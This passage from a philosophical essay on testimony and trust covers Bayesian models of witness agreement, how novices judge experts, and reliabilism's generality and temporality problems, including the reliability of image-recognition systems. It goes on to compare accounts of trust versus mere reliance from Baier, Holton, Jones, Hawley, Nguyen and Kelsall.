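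Jäger and Shackel use an equivalent formula against the transmission view. They suppose that knowledge requires a degree of belief of at least 0.8, and that the hearer takes the speaker's confidence as the measure of the speaker's reliability. A speaker with a confidence of 0.9 may then know something but fail to pass that knowledge on, because a hearer who starts with a confidence of one-sixth will only reach about 0.64. Conversely, a speaker with a confidence of 0.6 does not know, but can raise a hearer's confidence from 8/11, or about 0.73, to exactly 0.8.

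The first result is hard to reject. The second is less damaging than it looks because the hearer was already close to knowing before anyone spoke, so a defender of transmission can say that much of her knowledge rests on what she already had. The model also depends on treating confidence as a guide to reliability. Jäger and Shackel restrict it to people whom the hearer has accepted as authorities, and outside that group many confident people are usually wrong.

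### When witnesses agree

If a second assistant, equally reliable, examines the box independently and also says "recalled", the probability rises from 0.16 to about 0.78. A third would bring it to about 0.99. "Independently" means that, given the facts about the box, the second assistant's answer doesn't depend on the first one's. If she just reads out her colleague's label, she would say "recalled" whether or not it was true, and the probability stays at 0.16.

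Much ordinary agreement lies between these extremes. Suppose the second assistant copies her colleague half the time and examines the box herself the other half. Her agreement then raises the probability only to about 0.26. She may be just as accurate as before, so testing her accuracy alone would not reveal the copying. Agreement between two pharmacists who consult the same misprinted table is similarly weak evidence, even if they have never met.

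Agreement also counts for more when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose one of several equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and two witnesses each name a suspect. Each witness either recognised the robber and names him correctly, or saw nothing useful and picks a name at random. The hearer gives each witness an even chance of having recognised him.

| | Two suspects | A hundred suspects |
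|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given suspect did it, before any report | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| After one witness names him | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| After a second witness independently names him | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A single witness leaves the hearer in more doubt when there are a hundred suspects than when there are two, but two agreeing witnesses leave her in much less. Two people who are guessing will name the same man half the time if there are two suspects, but only once in a hundred times if there are a hundred. So when two witnesses agree on one name out of a hundred, she has good reason to think they weren't guessing. Her confidence that the first witness recognised the robber rises from 0.5 to 0.98, but only to 0.6 when there are two suspects.

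In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study models of this kind, in which the hearer doesn't know whether a witness is reliable and an unreliable one answers as if at random. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson emphasises the limits of such reasoning. If the hearer were certain that both witnesses were guessing, their agreement would leave the probability at one in a hundred. Their agreement would also prove little if they could have settled on a name together, or if both had seen the same man's photograph in the newspaper.

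### Judging experts one cannot follow

A hearer can do these sums only if she has some idea how reliable the witness is. Hardwig thought that a layman who cannot follow an expert's reasons has no way to establish that the person is an expert. Alvin Goldman was less pessimistic. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two supposed experts disagree.

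A novice listening to two experts argue may notice that one keeps answering objections while the other ignores them, even if he cannot assess their arguments. Goldman thought this could give the novice indirect grounds for preferring the first expert. But people can learn to debate well without learning the subject.

The novice can also find out how many other experts take each side, but, as with copied reports, greater numbers may add no evidence. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the novice knows what the guru thinks, he gains nothing by counting the followers. A large majority is good evidence only if at least some of its members would have dissented had the claim been false, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether they would.

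Degrees, licences and professional posts let the novice draw on other people's judgment of the experts. But he then has to trust the people who awarded them, and astrologers can also issue diplomas to one another. Another of Lackey's cases, which Faulkner discusses, shows how this can go wrong even when the novice chooses sensibly. Fred knows that Helen is trustworthy, so when she tells him that a certain woman is reliable about birds, he believes what the woman says about the albatross. But Helen is mistaken and the woman doesn't know what she is talking about, so Fred has relied on a bad informant despite behaving reasonably.

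Outsiders can sometimes see an informant's interests and biases more easily than his competence. A patient who doesn't understand pharmacology can still understand what a commission is. But an interest is only a reason for suspicion. A man who profits from selling a remedy may be right that it is safe, and the people who know most about a product often work for the company that makes it. Comparing experts with one another will not expose a bias they all share.

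Goldman thought that experts' track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice may be able to judge these records because some statements that only experts can assess when they are made can be checked by anybody later. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but when the day comes he can look up and see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic got the car to start.

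Judging informants by their track record works only if we find out whether they were right, and for many questions we find out too late or never. A patient who takes two medicines together and feels well has learned very little about a harmful interaction that affects one person in a thousand. Short records are also easy to overrate. An adviser who is right only 74 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting ten predictions in a row right. If a thousand people each predicted ten coin tosses, we should expect about one of them to get all ten right by chance.

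## Reliable over which cases, and at what time

A source's truth ratio is the share of its outputs that are true over a stated set of cases, and it can change greatly with the choice of cases. Suppose a man in a desert town where it rains seven days a year forecasts dry weather every morning. He is right on 358 days out of 365, so his truth ratio is about 98 per cent over the whole year, but it is zero over the wet days. His neighbours can rely on him when they hang out their washing, but the person who has to clear the flood channel before it rains cannot. An informant's track record is also a truth ratio, so anyone who uses one has to decide which cases to count.

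### Process reliabilism

Some philosophers explain justification in terms of truth ratios. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this theory process reliabilism. Goldman pointed out that we regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and as justified when they come from processes that mostly lead to the truth, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. The theory also fits our judgements that some beliefs are better justified than others. A walker who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has more justification for believing that it is a mountain goat than one who glimpses it on a distant hillside,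 and people who get a good look make fewer mistakes.

Goldman did not require a process to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. He thought our ordinary idea of justification was too vague to determine exactly what proportion of the beliefs a process produces must be true. Because even good reasoning can't be expected to reach true conclusions from false premises, he required only that reasoning yield mostly true conclusions when its premises are true.

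On this theory a person can be justified without being able to say why. Someone may have formed a belief on excellent evidence long ago and since forgotten the evidence. Laurence BonJour objected to this with the case of Norman, an unfailing clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else is clairvoyant. Norman has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. BonJour thought the belief irrational, although a reliable process had produced it.

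Goldman later replied that Norman does have evidence against his power, because if he were clairvoyant he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept coming true. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, supports this reply with the case of a clairvoyant baby who is too young to have such evidence. Beddor is inclined to think that when the baby senses that his father is in the kitchen, the baby is justified in believing it. If so, reliability can be enough for someone who has no reason to doubt her source, but an adult with good reason to doubt a source may not be justified in believing it, however good its record is.

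The word "tendency" in Goldman's definition is ambiguous. It could mean how often a process actually yields true beliefs over the long run, or its propensity to yield them, which also covers uses that never happen. Goldman left this open because people ordinarily assume the two match. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, insisted that reliability is a propensity. A thermometer can be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it, just as a rubber band can be elastic even if nobody ever stretches it. On this view, a source's good record is evidence of its reliability, which consists in what the source would do.

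An account of reliability must still specify which situations count. Good replicas, holograms or direct stimulation of the brain could fool almost anyone's eyes, so hardly any process would be reliable if every possible situation counted. Alston therefore called a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produced would be true across a wide variety of the circumstances people ordinarily meet. Similarly, a thermometer can be reliable even though it would give a wrong reading on the sun. Alston admitted that the line between typical and atypical circumstances is blurred and may move as technology and culture change.

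Alston also wanted the cases to vary, as a good arithmetic test includes both easy and hard problems. The desert forecaster shows that this can conflict with keeping the cases typical. He does very well on typical days, because nearly all are dry, but he scores 50 per cent on a test where half the days are wet, which would show whether he can tell a wet day from a dry one.

### Which process produced the belief

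Forming a belief is a single event that produces either a true belief or a false one. Only a type of process, which can happen many times, has a truth ratio. Conee and Feldman (1998) show how much trouble this causes in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. She has used vision, and she has judged a tree's species from the shape of its leaves. Because she is looking through glass, she has also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually can't do because most solid obstructions are opaque. The generality problem is to say which of these types of process has to be reliable for her belief to be justified.

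Conee and Feldman required a solution to follow a general principle, give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and remain a form of reliabilism. The last requirement means that it cannot simply divide processes into those that use adequate evidence and those that don't. They compared a reliabilist who picks the type case by case to someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races and finds out which type is suitable by looking at the results.

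In a passage from *Reliability and Justification* (1985) that Alston quotes, Richard Feldman named two ways in which the choice of type can go wrong. The single-case problem arises when the type is so narrow that Smith's belief is its only instance. The type's truth ratio is then 100 per cent if her belief is true and zero if it is false, so every true belief would be justified, including lucky guesses. The no-distinction problem arises when the type is so broad that beliefs of very different quality get the same rating. For example, Smith's belief that there is a tree in the garden and her belief about how many leaves it has could both belong to the type "forming a belief at a glance", although a quick glance is enough to establish only the first.

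Alston thought that treating reliability as a propensity solves the single-case problem, because a process that happens only once and yields a truth may still be one that would usually yield falsehoods. That seems right, but it does not tell us which process type to use. He suggested the type that corresponds to the mental function actually at work. Conee and Feldman replied that many functions are at work at once. Similarly, a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three descriptions are physically accurate.

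James Beebe proposed a more exact rule in 2004, which *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson 2013) examines in detail. Beebe considers only types whose instances all solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. He then keeps dividing such a type as long as a division changes the truth ratio. If Smith recognises trees better in good light, the description of the type includes the light, but it omits the day of the week if that makes no difference to how well she does. The relevant type is the broadest one that includes her belief and whose truth ratio no further division would change.

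Dutant and Olsson proved that this rule either fails to select a type or makes all true beliefs justified and all false ones unjustified. Suppose that 90 of the 100 beliefs of some type are true. We can divide the type into the 90 true beliefs, with a truth ratio of 100 per cent, and the 10 false ones, with a truth ratio of zero. Since the division changes the truth ratio, the rule requires it. The rule likewise requires us to divide any other type that contains both true and false beliefs, so it can select only types whose beliefs are all true or all false.

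Dutant and Olsson argue that it would not be enough to forbid divisions that refer to whether the belief is true. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had included a restriction like this in a similar rule for probabilities. Suppose that Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is usually wrong, but she is right much more often near maples. "Near maples" does not refer to whether her belief is true, yet it changes the truth ratio. The restricted rule could therefore count her as justified whenever she was in a street lined with maples, even though she couldn't tell a maple from any other tree with big leaves.

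According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a more recent version of Beebe's rule tries to meet these objections, while other reliabilists deny that they need to specify a unique type at all. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can tell that she has a reliable way of shooting, even if he cannot describe it in detail. This is a fair reply as long as Geraldine keeps taking the same kinds of shot. To predict whether she will score from the halfway line, her friend has to decide which of her earlier shots were similar enough to count.

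### Reliable for some inputs but not for most

The same difficulty can arise even when we have settled on a type of process. A recent argument uses the example of a person who cannot see a picture and believes whatever label an image-recognition system gives it. The designers tested the system on pictures they had kept out of its training, and more than 90 per cent of its labels were correct. But virtually every system of this kind is unreliable over all possible pictures, because a huge number of those pictures are meaningless static, and a system that cannot answer "none of these" will label them anyway.

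Restricting the set to realistic pictures may not help much. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues tested a system on pictures of vehicles at different angles. It made no mistakes on the usual poses but misclassified 97 per cent of the possible ones. For example, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. Newer systems may do better on unusual poses, but one system that does well on some range of inputs and badly on a wider one is enough for the argument.

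The argument assumes that people can get justified beliefs from such a system when they use it on the sort of pictures it handles well. They could not if reliability had to hold over all possible inputs. Most solutions to the generality problem put all uses of the system under one type of process, because the user goes through the same mental steps whichever picture the system has processed. Beebe's rule would separate them, but it leads to the collapse that Dutant and Olsson described. So a reliabilist who accepts the assumption has to measure reliability over only some of the cases within a type. Computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to computer methods, faces the same choice.

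We cannot judge a source's reliability only by the cases in which it succeeds. Jack Lyons discusses someone who tries to multiply two numbers by adding them together. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but for none of the other 99 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10. It would be absurd to call the method reliable because it works for that one pair.

The proposal that accompanies the argument restricts the cases by the content of the belief and by similarity to the actual input. If the label is "hammer", the system's performance on hammers is what counts, since it may recognise hammers well and printers badly. The inputs should differ from the actual picture only in plausible ways, so different lighting might count but a face with a third eye would not. Similarity can matter a great deal. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested systems that classify faces by gender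 and found an accuracy of around 99 per cent for white men but as low as 65.3 per cent for another group. On this proposal, a user might be justified in believing the label for a white man's face but not the label for a black woman's, even though the same system produced both.

The proposal also counts hammers that the system missed, which seems wrong for a user whose picture the system has just labelled "hammer". Suppose the system labels 50 pictures "hammer", 45 of them correctly, and gives another 30 pictures of hammers some other label. Its "hammer" labels are correct 90 per cent of the time, but if we include the hammers it missed, it is right in only 45 of 80 cases, or about 56 per cent. The user should prefer the 90 per cent figure, because she knows that her picture is not one of the 30. The missed hammers matter to someone who gets a different label and wants to conclude that the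 picture does not show a hammer.

A source can also be reliable over similar cases by luck. David Henderson and Terence Horgan describe a region full of fake barns where all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is always right in this region, but it is hard to call her justified. The proposal therefore adds that the reliability must not be accidental. A system trained mainly on white men's faces, for example, does well on them because of that training. But the proposal does not define "accidental" or specify how similar the inputs must be. A very wide range will include the overturned buses, and a very narrow one will bring back the single-case problem.

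Even if these details were settled, the user often could not apply the proposal. Suppose the label is "snowplough". Her belief may be justified if the picture shows a snowplough in an ordinary position, but not if it shows an overturned bus. Since she cannot see the picture, she has the same information in both cases. The proposal may therefore be right about justification without helping her decide whether to believe the label.

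### Reliable at what time

Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, pointed out that reliabilists seldom say which period a truth ratio should cover. He called choosing one the temporality problem. Storm forecasts, for example, have become more accurate with better instruments, and might become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Solving the generality problem would not tell us which period to choose. If we agreed that the relevant process was vision in bad light, we would still have to decide whether to count only this year's uses or also those of past and future centuries.

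Frise sets out several possible answers. A process has historical reliability at a given time if the truth ratio of all the beliefs it has produced up to then is high enough. It has proximate reliability if the truth ratio of the beliefs it produces near that time is high enough.

Suppose that a medicines helpline has given 9,000 answers, 99 per cent of them right, when it replaces its pharmacists with less experienced staff. Of the next 1,000 answers, 80 per cent are right. The helpline's historical truth ratio is now 97.1 per cent (9,710 right answers out of 10,000), while its recent one is 80 per cent. If a source must be right 90 per cent of the time to be reliable, the helpline is historically reliable but not proximately reliable. (Frise requires only slightly more true beliefs than false ones, and both figures would meet that threshold.) At that rate, the new staff would have to give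 8,100 answers, 1,620 of them wrong, before the historical figure fell to 90 per cent.

A person who calls today should use the 80 per cent figure, because the new staff will answer her. But recent figures can mislead too. When the new staff have given only 100 answers, the truth ratio for the last 1,000 is still about 97.1 per cent, because the old staff gave 900 of them. Counting only the last ten would exclude the old staff, but ten answers are too few to show how good the new staff are. If the caller can find out when the staff changed, she can count only the answers given since then.

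Frise thinks reliabilism fails whichever period is used to measure reliability. When a process is close to the threshold, a single true or false belief can decide whether everything it produces is justified. Beliefs could switch between justified and unjustified because of changes too small to notice. These objections are much weaker if justification comes in degrees, as Goldman said it does, because one answer in 10,000 changes the truth ratio by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

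Another of Frise's objections is harder to answer. We are confident that guesses are unjustified. If reliabilism is true and historical reliability is what matters, then guesses have not had a good truth ratio so far. But our remote ancestors' guesses may have drawn on things they had perceived unconsciously, and been right so often that most guesses in history have been true. Frise objects that we should not be able to rule this out by reflection alone.

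A reliabilist could reply that our confidence about guessing has always rested on an assumption about how guesses turn out. But then discoveries about the distant past could show that a guess made today is justified, which is hard to believe. Proximate reliability avoids this result, though it implies that our ancestors' guesses would have been justified at the time. Frise rejects this implication too, but it seems easier to accept, since those guesses would have drawn on information from our ancestors' senses.

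### Which figure to use for a rare question

Now suppose that the helpline's staff stay the same, but that they are right on 95 per cent of common questions and only 60 per cent of rare ones. If nine callers in ten ask common questions, the overall truth ratio is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

The helpline can truthfully say that 91.5 per cent of its answers are right. But if a hospital ward used the same staff and half of its questions were rare, only 77.5 per cent of the answers it got would be right.

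A patient who knows that her question is rare should use the 60 per cent figure, because most of the answers behind the 91.5 per cent figure were to questions unlike hers. The difference between the two figures can also change which source she should choose, as a comparison with a second helpline shows.

| | First helpline | Second helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Right on common questions | 95% | 90% |
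| Right on rare questions | 60% | 85% |
| Right overall, if nine in ten questions are common | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The first helpline is right more often overall, but on rare questions it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as the second. None of these figures measures how much harm each error does.

The patient could narrow the set further, to questions about her own tablet, at her dose, for people of her age. Under Salmon's rule, which Dutant and Olsson discuss, she should keep dividing as long as the divisions make a difference and do not refer to the outcome. In practice, she will soon run out of cases. If someone has tested the helpline on 100 rare questions and it got 60 right, its true rate on such questions is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If only five of those questions were about her tablet and it got three right, the score is still 60 per cent, but the true rate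 could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. She would do better to use the result for all 100, unless she has reason to think her tablet is unusual even among rare ones.

If she has no idea whether her question is rare and no reason to think it differs from other callers' questions, it is reasonable for her to use the 91.5 per cent figure. If she thinks it is as likely to be rare as common, she should use 77.5 per cent. A reliabilist who restricts the range to similar questions might still say that her belief is unjustified, because her question is in fact rare and the staff get only 60 per cent of rare questions right. But she can use that figure only if she can tell that her question is rare. She could find out by asking the adviser how often people call about her tablet, which he may well know even if he knows little about the drug.

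## Reliance, and what trust adds to it

A patient can know the helpline is often wrong about rare questions and still skip the cold remedy for a night because the adviser says it is unsafe. She relies on his answer, but it would be odd to say she trusts him.

### Relying without believing

For Holton, relying on something to happen means planning around the supposition that it will. People can rely in this sense on ropes, clocks and even enemies. A general who leaves a bridge lightly defended as bait relies on the enemy to attack it. He may think an attack only slightly more likely than not and still base his battle plan on it, because his other plans are worse.

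Reliance and belief can each occur without the other. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a climber who has nothing to hold except the hand of a partner whose grip she doubts. If she grabs it, her safety depends on his holding on, whether or not she believes he will. A man may also confidently predict that his neighbour will mow the lawn on Saturday but plan nothing around it. If the neighbour stays in bed, the man's prediction was wrong, but none of his plans have failed.

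Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, describes reliance instead as an expectation that something will happen. That definition would exclude the climber, so Holton's is more useful here. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, uses the term predictive trust for reliance together with a belief that things will turn out as hoped. His example is someone who arrives at work without his keys and counts on a colleague to let him in, because she always comes in early. If she is late that morning, he is stuck outside, but she has not betrayed him.

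Reliance also responds to reasons that have no bearing on belief. If someone offered the climber £1,000 to go down on an old rope, she would have a new reason to rely on it but no new reason to think it sound. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle about trust, which most philosophers describe as a kind of reliance even though it does not respond to practical reasons in the way reliance does. The money would not give her a reason to trust the man who said the rope was safe.

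### Disappointed, let down or betrayed

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier considered a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. People with nowhere else to buy food may have to keep shopping there. They can rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him careful, even if they no longer trust anyone involved. She pointed out that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers also rely on how other people will react, without trusting them.

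Baier's test for distinguishing trust from reliance is that people we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, whereas people and things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Kant's neighbours, for example, merely relied on his regular habits, so they could only be disappointed if he broke them.

Most later writers have reduced this test to betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that they have dropped Baier's middle case, being let down. A goalkeeper whose defender fails to cover the near post has been let down, but it would be melodramatic of him to call it betrayal. An author who misses the deadline he agreed with a journal editor also lets her down. If he finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, she may well feel betrayed.

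The paper explains the difference by loyalty, in the sense of standing by one party against others. If the getaway driver for a bank robbery fails to bring a fast car, she lets the gang down, but if she tells the police about the plan, she betrays them. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then tells the police also breaks their trust, but he does not betray them, because he was never one of them.

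This seems right, and it also fits the pharmacists. A pharmacist who answers the patient carelessly lets her down, while one who takes a commission to call a drug safe comes closer to betraying her, because he has sided with the manufacturer. Being let down is therefore the better mark of trust, and betrayal is a special case of it.

A person can betray us without harming us. Kelsall imagines that Sally tells Joanne a secret and Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies before she can repeat it. The secret is still safe, but Joanne has betrayed Sally. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, argues that someone can betray our trust even while doing exactly what we trusted them to do, for instance if they do it only because somebody forces them.

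He also argues that a person can stay true to a promise without doing what she promised. Suppose a woman promises to wake her brother at five for a train, hears at four that no trains are running, and lets him sleep. Her brother has no complaint against her. So whether someone has let us down depends partly on how she responded to our dependence on her, and a rope or a clock cannot respond to that.

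### Self-interest and goodwill

If trust is reliance plus something else, that addition should explain why people, unlike ropes, can let us down. Russell Hardin looked for it in self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a trustworthy person counts the truster's interests among his own because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. His account suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain.

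The encyclopedia objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. Hardin's account implies that he is trustworthy, because he has adopted enough of their interests to keep them in their jobs. The women would disagree if they knew why he had hired them.

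Hardin could reply that trust usually concerns a particular task. The women can trust their employer to pay them on time, but it doesn't follow that they can trust him to respect them. This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why they would feel wronged on learning his motive even if he had never paid them a day late.

Baier thought trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. Someone who trusts makes herself vulnerable to ill will or indifference that she does not expect. She also gives the other person some discretion over how to look after what she has put in his care. This discretion has limits, and a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple exceeds them even if he means well. Discretion also makes abuses easier to hide. A surgeon or plumber can pass off careless work as an honest judgement that turned out badly, so in trusting them we also trust them not to mislead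 us about what they did.

One objection is that trust often needs no goodwill. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for his professionalism. Baier allowed that the goodwill might be minimal. Her example is a woman who walks into lonely library stacks, glances at the few people there and carries on. She trusts them with her peace and safety for the next few minutes. If one of them seized her from behind to teach her to be more careful, he would violate that trust even if he meant well. But the more minimal the goodwill, the less it explains. Karen Jones, who once defended a version of this view, came to think that if goodwill is understood broadly enough, attributing it to someone means only that they have some positive motive.

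Holton raised a different problem, which is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Cogley develops the case using the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Suppose Madoff tells a kind-hearted investor that a deal will collapse without her money and that he is counting on her. He is relying on her goodwill, but if she says no, he will shrug and look for someone else, and it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

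Cogley repairs the account by adding that a person who trusts believes the other owes her goodwill because of their relationship, as friends and spouses owe it to each other. Madoff is only pretending to be a friend and knows that his victim owes him nothing.

This deals with the trickster, but it may exclude much ordinary trust. Cogley considers a customer who trusts her dry cleaner and gets her new shirt back with a tear in it. He replies that she is angrily disappointed rather than betrayed, so hers may not be the kind of trust he is analysing. That reply depends on the shortened version of Baier's test. The customer has a complaint against the cleaner that she could not have against her washing machine, so he has let her down. He also owed her careful work, whatever he felt about her.

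### The participant stance and being counted on

Holton proposed that trust is reliance from what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the participant stance, the attitude we take towards people as responsible agents whom we can resent or thank. According to Holton, someone who trusts another person is ready to feel betrayed if that person lets them down and grateful if not. His account does not require the trusted person to have any particular motive, and it explains why nobody trusts a thermometer, since resenting one makes no sense.

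Pamela Hieronymi developed the idea by suggesting that the truster expects the other person to act because of the reasons that person has. Cogley objects that drivers do this at every four-way stop. A driver who arrives first relies on the others to let him go first, because he knows that they want to avoid accidents and fines. If one of them pulls out ahead of him, he may be angry, but he won't feel betrayed. Cogley adds that he wouldn't feel betrayed even if the other driver had told him earlier that day why she stops.

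A defender of Holton could answer that the driver was never ready to feel betrayed, so on Holton's definition he was not trusting anyone. This works, but as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues, if we define trust partly by our vulnerability to betrayal, we still have to explain what betrayal is. We wanted to know why the neighbour can resent Kant for reading out the time from a watch he knows to be faulty, but not for oversleeping. Holton's account correctly implies that the first case involves trust and the second doesn't, but only if we already know which of them warrants resentment.

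Jones describes in more detail what the truster expects. In 1996 she described trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter at hand, together with an expectation that the thought of our counting on them will move them to act. She later dropped the goodwill requirement. On her newer account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on them to do something as a reason to do it.

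This explains how trusting someone differs from expecting her to be kind to everybody, and why trust can be unwelcome. An acquaintance who assumes that we will drive him to the airport compliments us by thinking us kind, but we may still wish that he weren't counting on us.

The Madoff case is a problem for Jones's account too, since the thought that he is counting on her is just what would move his kind-hearted victim. Faulkner's similar account avoids this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, he distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust, in which the truster thinks that the other person ought to be dependable and will be for that reason. Madoff can predict that his victim will help him, but he can hardly think that she ought to.

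A harder case is a pharmacist who checks every prescription twice because his professional code requires it. He would check just as carefully if he thought nobody was counting on him. The patient surely can trust him, although her dependence on him is not one of his reasons for checking. One could say that it matters indirectly, because the profession adopted the code for the sake of patients, but his own reason is still that the code requires it.

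### Commitment and distrust

Katherine Hawley's account drops the requirement about motives. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. Suppose a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities, and a colleague eats what he leaves. She relies on him, but she can't fairly complain if he brings less one day. Suppose instead that they enjoy eating together and he has told her what he plans to bring tomorrow. She may then have a fair complaint if he turns up with nothing.

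Commitments need not be promises. Hawley thought that by answering a question, such as whether there is any beer in the fridge, someone commits to answering honestly. So when the pharmacist answers the patient's question, he commits himself to an honest answer. His job arguably commits him to a competent one too. Madoff's victim, by contrast, has made no commitment.

*Trusting What Ought to Happen* recounts that Hawley also wanted to explain distrust, which she thought philosophers usually neglected or misunderstood. On her account, to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment and yet not rely on her to keep it. If the colleague starts bringing her own sandwiches, she no longer relies on the man's leftovers, but she doesn't distrust him. She needn't doubt his goodwill or think that he would be unmoved if she counted on him. Neither trust nor distrust applies, on Hawley's account,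 because he never committed to feeding her. If he had promised her lunch and she packed sandwiches in case he forgot, she would be distrusting him.

That definition needs a small change. A woman whose friend has promised her a lift may take the bus because she feels like being alone. She believes that he has a commitment and doesn't rely on him to keep it, but she doesn't distrust him. In *First trust paper published* (2017), a blog post about his article on Hawley, the philosopher Jonathan Tallant amends the definition so that distrust requires declining to rely on someone because of reservations, which the woman on the bus doesn't have.

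In *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, Kirton (2018) argues that the problem affects every account of trust as reliance plus something else. A landlady whose new lodger has promised to water the plants may be undecided about whether to trust him. But Hawley's original definitions imply that she already trusts or distrusts him, because she believes that he has a commitment and she must either rely on him or not. Kirton also argues that a person can distrust someone while relying on him in the way that these accounts call trust. He concludes that the word "trust" covers both an activity of relying and a state of assurance, and that distrust is wariness, the opposite of assurance.

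Philosophers who think motives matter have another objection. Suppose a landlord relies on his tenant to pay the rent because he has threatened her. She has a commitment to pay, but he seems to be depending on her fear. Hawley could reply that the landlord relies on the threat, not the commitment. Kelsall replies more generally that the relationship determines which motives matter. We may expect friends to act out of goodwill, but we can trust a politician who is committed to public service for whatever reason. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) likewise holds that people judging whether to trust officials should consider what commitments the officials have and whether they are keeping them.

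Of these accounts, Hawley's does best with strangers and professionals, the people the patient has to deal with. Kirton's objections count against Hawley's definition of distrust and suggest that trusting someone involves an attitude we can have or lack whether or not we rely on them.

### Trust with no extra ingredient

Some theorists see no deep difference between trust and reliance. On what Jones called risk-assessment accounts, we trust people when we rely on them because we think the risk of doing so is low. Their motives matter only as evidence of what they will do.

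Oddly, this account implies that a kidnapper who is confident that the family will pay trusts them, since he relies on them and thinks the risk is low. A defender could accept that and say that "trust" is a broad word, since we also trust that the car will start. But Sally's secret is harder for the account to explain. Joanne broke Sally's trust even though what Sally feared did not happen. Sally's complaint is about how Joanne treated her, and an account based only on the chances of good and bad outcomes leaves that out. The patient may be content to leave it out too if she only wants to know whether the medicines are safe, unless trusting a speaker can itself give her a reason to believe him.

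Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that trust is more than reliance but denies that we can trust only agents. He argues that, in one sense of the word, to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but looks before each step. On a pavement, she walks without thinking about the ground. Nguyen would say that she trusts the pavement but only relies on the field. Trust of this kind is a general disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

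Nguyen points out that people talk about objects in this way. A guide to trail running warns readers not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, although runners can't always avoid stepping on them. Survivors of earthquakes write that they can no longer trust the ground. Nguyen says they speak of betrayal because we build such things into our own functioning, so their failure affects us much as shaking hands or a failing memory would. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also maintains that people really do trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and our own senses that we need before we can form any justified beliefs.

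One could object that anger at a broken ladder is really anger at whoever made it. Sanford Goldberg has suggested that we hold designers to account when their products fail us. Nguyen replies that nobody designed the ground, and that a climber wondering about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, which may have little to do with the manufacturer.

That reply is convincing, but it does not show that a rope can let a climber down in Baier's sense. Nguyen agrees that we cannot morally criticise an object, and he says his account describes one form of trust among others. Each form can exist without the other. The patient may never think to question the printed table, yet have no complaint against it if it is wrong. If her pharmacist answers carelessly, she can have a complaint against him even though she questioned him closely.

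### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Kelsall argues that trust is not a kind of reliance. Suppose Sarah needs someone to look after her cat. She thinks her friends Tom and Anna would do it equally well, and she asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but she would rightly protest if Anna concluded that Sarah didn't trust her. Kelsall also imagines a regulator that has to treat three organisations alike. It thinks two of them are trustworthy, but it supervises all three closely because of the third.

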